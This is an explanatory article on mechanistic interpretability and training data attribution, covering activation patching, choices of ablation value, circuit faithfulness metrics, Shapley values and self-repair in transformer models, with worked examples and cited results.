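# Ranking neurons, circuits and training data by how much an AI model depends on them

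## What does it mean for a model to depend on a component or a training example?

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the network on examples of text. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, or which examples led to it. Researchers therefore remove something and see what changes. In mechanistic interpretability, the field of reverse-engineering neural networks, they disable part of the trained network. In training data attribution, they retrain the network without some of its examples. Both experiments quickly come to require a lot of computation, so much of the work in the two fields goes into scores that estimate the effect of a removal without carrying it out.

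### The parts of a transformer

The usual design for a language model is the decoder-only transformer, whose parts Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in a common notation. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer. A layer has two blocks, and each block adds its output to the total. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update x → x_next in one layer is

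x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block consists of several attention heads side by side. For each position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then copies a transformed version of the stream from those positions to the current one, in proportion to the weights. Heads are the parts that move information between tokens. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network) works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. Neuron j multiplies the stream by its input weights k_j, passes the result through a non-linear function σ to get a single number, its activation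 s_j, and adds its output weights v_j to the stream in that proportion:

s_j = σ(k_j · x_mid), and MLP(x_mid) = the sum of s_j v_j over all neurons j

Many recent models have an extra gating matrix at this point, but a neuron is still one activation with one set of output weights. A "component" is any of these parts that a researcher can score: a neuron, a head, a whole MLP block, or a connection between two of them.

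Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because every block adds to the same stream, one component's output can affect any later component, even one many layers further on. We can't credit each component with a separate share of the final total, because removing a component also changes the input to everything after it, and the later parts respond non-linearly.

Training sets the model's weights. For each batch of training text, the model predicts the next token, a loss function measures the error, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the whole pipeline as three steps, which are choosing the training data, applying the learning algorithm, and measuring the trained model. It also gives each training example a weight, with zero leaving the example out. The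 final measurement, such as the loss on one test question, is then a function of these example weights, and attribution means predicting how the measurement changes when the example weights change.

### The removal effect

A removal effect is a difference between two runs of a model, or between two trainings, on a stated measure.

For components, the cleanest version uses a pair of matched inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and the prompt "The Louvre is in". The first is the clean input, the one that elicits the behaviour under study. The second is the corrupted input, which differs in one key fact and calls for another answer. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted input and saves the activations, then runs it on the clean input while overwriting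 one component's activation with the saved one. In the form that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give, the effect of component e is

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is the clean input, x_corr is the corrupted input, M_e is the activation of component e on a given input, and Y is the measure. Y is often the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If "Rome" scores 4 higher than "Paris" in the clean run but only 1 higher in the patched run, the component's removal effect is 1 − 4 = −3.

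The choice of corrupted input determines what the score measures. Heimersheim and Nanda note that using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that process the prompt's language, whereas using activations from the Louvre prompt locates those that process the landmark. A component that does the same job on both prompts shows no effect, however much the model depends on it. Researchers can also overwrite the activation with zero or an average, which removes more than one fact at a time.

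The choice of measure matters just as much. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of individual weights to zero in OLMo-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (1 would be perfect), rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Evidently, a model can still often pick the best of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its free text.

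For a training example z in a dataset D, the definition has the same shape. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

where θ(D) stands for the model that results from training on D and m for the measure. (The order of subtraction is the reverse of the one above: intact minus altered.) The same comparison works for a group of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the change in test loss after retraining without the group as the natural ground truth.

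Training involves chance, unlike a single run of a fixed model. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two training runs on identical data give different models, and comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it mixes the example's effect with random variation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of retrained models. In a small regression task, they found one data point whose removal moved the average prediction most, and another whose removal moved the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix every random choice in advance and ask how one specific model would have turned out without the example. The usual question is how removing the example would change the average result of a fresh training run. An example can matter a good deal to the specific model and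 little to the average, or the reverse.

### Active, contributing, sufficient, necessary

Claims about what a model "uses" tend to run together four different things.

The weakest claim is that a component is active during a behaviour. A car's brake lights come on whenever the driver brakes, but removing the bulbs does not lengthen the stopping distance. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied the methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early video-game machines, and found that some transistors switched in close step with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The chip's design was already known, and the transistors shown in the paper had no direct part in setting that brightness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models. If the activations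 in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, that shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. An earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. The three remaining claims all require an intervention.

A component contributes if changing it shifts the measure, even when the behaviour survives. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while setting neurons to zero one after another. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron at zero and 0.46 with a second also at zero. The second neuron therefore contributed to the answer, but the model didn't need it, since "Paris" was still the top answer.

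A component is sufficient for a behaviour if it is enough to bring the behaviour about, even if another component could do the same. Heimersheim and Nanda test for sufficiency by patching from clean to corrupted. They run the model on the corrupted input, insert the component's clean activation, and check whether the right answer returns. Their example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back. But the neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head copied, so "sufficient" here does not mean that the neuron could produce the answer without the head. Li and Subramani use the word more strictly, for a set of components that reproduces the behaviour on its own.

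A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* gives the example of a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in various places, where all the ones with no proper picture have a damaged video card. In a model, researchers can test for necessity by ablating a component, or by patching it from a corrupted run into a clean one, and seeing what breaks. In OLMo-1B, a smaller model from the same family as the one above, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights that earlier researchers had named Super Weights. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold and accuracy on the science test dropped to 27%, where guessing gives about 25%. The result is more striking because these are single weights, smaller than any component. Large weights are not always necessary, though. In five other models, the same team zeroed weights it had picked by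 size alone and found no measurable effect.

Neither of the last two claims implies the other. If a behaviour needs both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary, and removing one at a time makes both seem to contribute nothing. The dentate gyrus, a region of the brain's memory system, is an example of the second pattern. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need this region, which could easily have hidden the fact that it can be sufficient for retrieval. The article also cautions that an experiment shows a part is dispensable only under the conditions of that experiment, and the same applies to models. A component, an example or a set should therefore be called indispensable only when removing it destroys the behaviour because nothing else in the model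 or the data makes up for the loss.

### Why nobody has the full table

Experimenters disabled every transistor in a simulation of the game chip, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, but the experimenters warn against calling any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", since each carries out some simple operation that the game happens to need. Even this complete record of single removals doesn't explain how the chip works, and no such record exists for language models.

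Part of the reason is the number of components. The models that Li and Subramani studied have two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Exact patching takes a separate run for each component on each input. With the thousand examples per task that Li and Subramani used, the neuron table for one task in the largest of these models would take about 350 million runs. Connections require even more computation. Méloux and colleagues report that each connection takes two runs per input, and they computed exact scores only for one task in gpt2-small, a model from 2019. A researcher can't avoid many of these runs by testing on a few inputs, because Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of the same connection varies widely from one input to the next.

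Removing components one at a time also misses their combined effects. In the experiment of Qin and colleagues, setting a third neuron to zero cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.46 to 0.000005 and its rank to 30,698, though nothing in the first two steps suggested this would happen. Removing several parts together can also do less damage than removing one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a toy circuit with three parts that should output a bit b. One part supplies b, the other two both supply a different bit a, and the circuit combines all three by exclusive-or, which cancels equal values. Removing any one part makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of a leaves it correct. To catch every such case, a researcher would have to test every subset of components. N components have 2^N subsets, which is about 10^70 for 234 components.

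A smarter search may not help. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the vital neurons of a neural circuit, or a smallest set that is sufficient by itself, is a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. The proof relies on circuits that are hard to simulate, and a single run of a transformer is not hard to simulate, so the result does not apply directly to transformers. Even so, a transformer has too many subsets of components to test them all.

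Retraining takes even more compute. Each entry in a table for training examples requires a full training run, or several if the researcher wants to average out chance, and there can be billions of examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call computing influence this way "prohibitively expensive". Measuring groups of examples brings back the problem of subsets on a far larger scale.

Finally, access limits what outsiders can test. When a developer keeps the weights private and offers a model only through an interface, outsiders can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot set an activation to zero. Many developers who publish their weights still keep the training data private, so no one else can retrain the model.

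### What researchers rank, and with which scores

Researchers rank components, circuits and training examples. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that its discoverers claim carries out a behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the graph showing which components feed into which others. Researchers usually build a circuit from the scores of its parts, then judge the whole by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

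The component scores that take the least compute use the size of weights or activations, or how a component connects to others. Other scores come from decoding a component. A probe, which is a small classifier, tests what can be predicted from its activations, and vocabulary projection translates its output into tokens. Gradient methods use the slope of the measure to estimate the effect of patching, which lets them score all components at once. Relevance propagation uses fixed rules to divide the output among components, working backwards layer by layer. Learned masks give every component an adjustable switch and train the switches to turn off as many components as possible while preserving the behaviour.

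*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) distinguishes four families of methods for estimating how much a model depends on a training example. Influence functions use gradients and curvature to estimate how the model would change if one example had slightly less weight. Marginal-contribution methods, which borrow the Shapley value from game theory, average the effect of adding an example to many different subsets of the data. Training-dynamics methods follow an example's effect through the steps of training. The fourth family fits a substitute model that takes little compute and uses it to predict the result of retraining on other subsets.

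## What happens when a component is actually removed?

Researchers judge the scores that take less compute by how well they predict the results of ablation and activation patching, in which the experimenter changes the component's activation directly. Removing a component from a transformer means replacing its activation with another value, because the later layers still need a value to compute with. The experimenter has to choose that value, and the measured effect depends on the choice.

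### Zero, mean and resample ablation

In zero ablation, the experimenter sets the activation to zero on every input, so that the component adds nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a neuron's activation is always 10, whatever the text. It adds the same vector, ten times its output weights, to the residual stream at every position, and the later layers adjusted to that vector's presence during training. Setting the neuron to zero removes the vector and can ruin the model's output, so the neuron looks vital even though its activation carries no information about the text.

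In mean ablation, the experimenter replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. This neuron's average is 10, so the removal effect is zero and the neuron looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model relies on the constant but the neuron doesn't help it distinguish between inputs.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a neuron is at 8 on half of all inputs and at 12 on the other half, zero ablation shifts it by 8 or 12, and mean ablation shifts it by 2. An engineer who plans to delete the neuron without replacing it needs zero ablation, while a researcher who wants to know where the model distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre needs mean ablation.

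An average can also be a value that the component never takes. A neuron that is at 0 half the time and at 20 the other half has an average of 10, which the later layers never receive from it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero. Resample ablation avoids the problem by using the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. The experimenter then learns what happens when the component passes on information about the wrong input.

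A resampled value is realistic on its own, but it may be inconsistent with the model's other activations. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a random half of the individual activations inside the attention heads of the language model Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% with averages, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with resampled values. Setting each neuron to its most common value preserved the most accuracy, at 51%. However, the comparison puts resampling at a disadvantage because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, none of which resembles the test text.

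Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, ablated the 1% of units that responded most strongly to each of 67 points of English grammar, in seven models. Most of the neurons they examined have activations centred on zero, so zero and mean ablation nearly coincide for those neurons. In five of the models, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT2-XL, where average activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The high correlations are limited evidence that the methods agree, because the team used a single mean pooled over all units in all layers, and the two experiments are almost identical in a model where that mean is close to zero.

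### Patching in both directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched input, such as the Louvre prompt for the Colosseum prompt. Its theory comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate step. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the effect is the change in the measure Y, and the intermediate step is the component e. With M_e again standing for the component's activation, the total effect of corrupting the prompt is

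TE = Y(x_corr, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

The part that passes through e, which statisticians call the natural indirect effect, is the removal effect S(e) from the previous section, where the prompt stays clean and only e behaves as if it had changed. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common methods for finding circuits measure the opposite direction, in which the experimenter starts from the corrupted run and restores one component:

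R(e) = Y(x_corr, M_e(x)) − Y(x_corr, M_e(x_corr))

Corrupting a component in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give completely different results. Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a total effect of −8. If the model needs two heads to produce "Rome", corrupting either one in the clean run lowers the difference by the full 8 points, but restoring either one in the corrupted run has no effect. If either head is enough, corrupting one has no effect and restoring one raises the difference by all 8 points. Corrupting therefore tests whether a head is necessary, and restoring tests whether it is sufficient, so the two methods can rank heads very differently. With either method, researchers average over many pairs of prompts because the exact effect varies between pairs.

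### The case for optimal ablation

A replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes what the component knew about the input, and it may also insert something false. The activation from the Louvre prompt removes "Colosseum" but also adds "Louvre", and a later layer may act on the addition. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a method intended to measure deletion with as little as possible of the second kind of damage, which they call spoofing. They replace the activation with the constant that hurts the model least:

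a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(x, a)

L(x, a) measures how much the output on x differs from the intact model's output when the component is fixed at a. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train models.

They ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component, which means replacing the component's output with something that contains no information about the particular input. Zeros, averages and activations from unrelated inputs all meet that condition. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the extra damage from the worse one can't be due to the missing information, because both remove all of it. They conclude that the lowest damage is the right measure. A random replacement drawn independently of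 the input can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by the separate constants, and an average is never below its smallest term.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification (IOI), a common task in this literature. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The results in the table's patching column use activations from the same sentence with other names.

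| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with patching | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |

For the median head or MLP block, about eight-ninths of the damage under zero ablation was avoidable. The rank correlations matter more for ranking components. Mean, resample and optimal ablation rank them in roughly the same order as patching, but zero ablation changes the order considerably.

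The choice of ablation method also made a large difference for circuits. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections for the IOI task and ablated all the others, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under patching, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling.

Optimal ablation is defined by minimizing damage, so lower damage is not independent evidence for the method. Li and Janson's comparison with handmade circuits is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the handmade one. Under the other methods, automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss, which would suggest that the experts had missed most of what mattered. Li and Janson attribute the larger gap to spoofing, which is plausible but assumes that the experts were nearly right.

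Optimal ablation can also miss a neuron that the model depends on. The best constant for the neuron at 10 is 10, so optimal ablation shows no effect, even if the model would collapse without that constant. The best constants depend on what else the experimenter has ablated, so a search that tests thousands of candidate circuits one after another would have to retune the constants for each circuit.

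Optimal constants also changed the results of restoring components, concentrating the measured effect in fewer layers. In causal tracing, a method from 2022, the experimenter adds random noise to the representation of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores some components and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2 XL but replaced the noise with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

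Later researchers have mostly kept the simpler replacements and used a second one as a check. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation and leaves optimal ablation to future work. Li and Subramani also chose zeros, then repeated their main experiments with averages. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on patching from matched inputs, on the grounds that zeros and averages can both push activations outside their normal range. It uses those two only as checks.

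A set of attention heads can look like a good circuit when all the other heads are removed, yet nearly superfluous when the set itself is removed. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to languages with little training text, uses mean ablation for its main results and zero ablation as a harsher test. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of heads preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but setting that same set to zero reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the set's work, or that zeroing the rest may have removed heads that were interfering.

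### Six choices behind a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six ways in which ablation experiments on circuits differ:

- the size of the parts, from whole layers down to single neurons
- whether the experimenter replaces a component's whole output, a single connection, or an entire path from input to output
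- the replacement value
- whether the replacement applies at every token or only at certain positions
- whether the experimenter corrupts a clean run or restores a corrupted one
- whether the intervention falls on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices combine into four tests. In a clean run, corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and corrupting everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit differs from corrupting everything else because the clean signal can also leave the restored components along connections outside the circuit.

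Miller and colleagues then took the published IOI circuit and varied the test. They computed its faithfulness from logit differences:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%, measured by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at the positions where the circuit did not use those heads. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating at every position, while computing the averages from more prompts raised it.

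Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The IOI circuit's discoverers had used the first method, and the second gave the circuit a substantially higher score.

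The choice of replacement value mattered most for a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When every component of the model was replaced with its average activation, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Under resampling it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. Accuracy was also 0% when only the components outside the circuit were resampled, though the circuit was found in a search for where recall happens and was not claimed to be complete.

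Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so methods can disagree without one being right and the rest mistaken. Their example is a Tracr model, a tiny transformer that researchers compile from a written program, so its workings are known. At each position, the model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only token positions, which are the same on every input. Like the neuron at 10, this connection is essential under zero ablation and has no effect under resampling.

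An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits had counted that connection as part of the true circuit. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, so they were bound to miss the connection, and this mismatch looked like a failure of the methods. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and redefined the true circuit to match resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

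Researchers should decide what an ablation is meant to test before choosing a method. If a circuit is described in terms of connections or particular token positions, it should be tested at that level. Researchers must also choose whether the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over IOI prompts preserves that expectation, since every such prompt calls for a name. Replacing them with zeros or with averages over ordinary web text would not, so "mean ablation" means little unless the researcher specifies which inputs were averaged.

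### Comparing with a random removal

Suppose that a model's accuracy on addition falls from 80% to 20% when a researcher ablates its supposed addition circuit. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because removing any set of components takes away some of the network's capacity. Li and Subramani therefore ablate a second set as well, which they draw at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type. They define the circuit's necessity as

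necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy is 60% without the random set, the necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. Leaving out the control would have given 0.75.

Matching the types matters because an MLP block usually contributes far more than a single head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set that ignored type would consist almost entirely of heads, so removing it would do little harm and the circuit would look more important than it is. Under the matched comparison, necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks that Li and Subramani studied. It was low for the sixth, evaluating logical expressions, even though the circuit for that task had contained much the same components from one example to the next.

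Comparison with random units matters more as more units are removed. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the 0.5% most responsive units to zero, accuracy on the grammar tests fell by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. At 1%, the drops were 7.61 and 1.68 points. At 5%, they were 15.17 and 12.72 points. Removing random units lowered accuracy almost as much at 5%, so that result is the weakest evidence of the three that the chosen units had anything to do with grammar, even though the drop was the largest.

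The random units also have to be ablated in the same way as the chosen ones. When activations were replaced with the pooled average instead of zero, the drop from ablating the chosen 1% barely changed, from 7.61 to 7.88 points, but the drop from ablating random units rose from 1.68 to 5.82. Ablating random units then caused most of the damage that ablating the chosen ones did. The comparison also needs more than one random draw, because results can vary widely between draws. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random heads cut performance on the mathematics problems by 6% on average, with a standard deviation almost as large.

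Comparing the chosen components with a random set doesn't show whether they matter for one task or for all of them, so some researchers also measure the damage to other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, patching the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B cut accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points and accuracy on tasks from other domains by 0.4 points.

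## Why can an important component look dispensable when it is removed alone?

Suppose that a model's output depends on three components:

output = max(A, B) + 0.2C

The term max(A, B) is the larger of A and B. All three components are at 1, which makes the output 1.2, and removing a component means setting it to 0. Removing A alone changes nothing, because B is still at 1, and removing B alone changes nothing either. Removing C lowers the output by 0.2. A ranking by single removals therefore puts C first and gives A and B a score of zero. Yet removing A and B together lowers the output by 1, five times as much as removing C. (Two copies of one document in a training set can hide each other's influence in the same way.)

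The Shapley value gives A and B credit for the job they share. A's Shapley value is the average drop in output when A is removed, taken over every order in which the three components can be removed one after another. In three of the six orders, B is removed before A, so removing A lowers the output by 1. In the other three, removing A doesn't lower the output at all. A's value is therefore 0.5, and so is B's. C's value is 0.2, because removing C lowers the output by 0.2 in every order. The three values add up to 1.2, the whole output.

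Single-removal scores suit an engineer who wants to delete one component and keep everything else, because they correctly show that deleting A alone doesn't change the output. Shapley values are suited to dividing credit for the output among the components. Neither list is a safe guide to deleting several components at once. Deleting every component with a single-removal score of zero would remove both A and B. The Shapley values don't show that A and B back each other up either, because the formula 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.2C gives exactly the same values, even though removing A alone under that formula lowers the output by 0.5.

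### Later layers that make up the loss

Because every block of a transformer adds to the residual stream, it helps to write the same formula as a sum:

output = A + max(0, B − A) + 0.2C

Suppose component A adds 1 to the output, and a later component B adds whatever is missing. In a normal run B adds nothing, but when A is removed B adds 1, so the output stays the same. A's direct effect, the amount it adds to the output itself, is 1, but its removal effect is 0. Researchers call this pattern self-repair, in which later components change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of what was lost.

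"Interpretability in the Wild", which described the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, reports an early case. When the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, were ablated, other heads took over some of the copying. The paper calls these heads "backup name movers" and suggests that dropout may be the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which encourages redundancy.

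McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters, trained without dropout. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The team measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer by passing that layer's output through the model's final conversion into logits. They then ablated the layer by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured how far the same logit fell.

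Ablating a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to that logit, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers. On most prompts and in most layers, the logit fell by less. To find out why, researchers measured the direct effects of all later layers again after each ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than before. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

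Late MLP blocks responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation, they lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them had a large effect, so the comparison gives little information about repair there.

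### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time in several families of models, running them on ordinary training text. For Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens. They defined self-repair as

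self-repair = change in the logit of the correct token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and found it for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied so much that they doubted any simple rule could describe it. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the entire lost effect on another. Some heads with a large direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the damage from ablating them.

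Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, then

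change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a token whose logit is 15, and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's direct effect. For one head in a small Pythia model, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation, which is another reason to be careful with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to get this average, and they present it as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise share.

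They also traced erasure to small sets of neurons. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most when one head was removed made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

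These models were not trained to withstand ablation, which never happens in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the models can compensate for it through what they call iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Under this hypothesis, if one head fails to do its job, the error is still there for a later head to reduce. In support, they report that backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text, so these heads are not dedicated spares. They also mention a difficulty for the hypothesis, which is that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have any backup.

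Because repair is incomplete, researchers can still find circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose a large part of its measured effect and still be included. Near the cut-off, a head with a strong backup could be excluded while a less useful head without one is included.

### Backups or counterweights?

A later component may seem to take over for an ablated one without being a backup. In the erasure example, the neuron had been counteracting the early component's output all along, and the ablation left it nothing to counteract. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases. Suppose A adds 1 to the model's output. If B is a true backup for A, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If B only subtracts 0.7 of whatever A adds, removing both lowers the output by 0.3, the same as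 removing A alone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of the second sort. They gave four open models true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the difference between the verdicts. Instead of deleting the core, they changed its signal by degrees. A dose λ of 1 leaves the core as it is, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much another unit r, such as a later neuron, contributed to the correct verdict at each dose:

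E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A counterweight is a unit whose support for the verdict rises as the core's signal weakens, so its slope γ_r is negative. The team found that support changed in close to a straight line for 68 of the 81 units they tested, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. If a component switched on only after the core had failed, its support would instead stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted most of the variation at the half-doses between them. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

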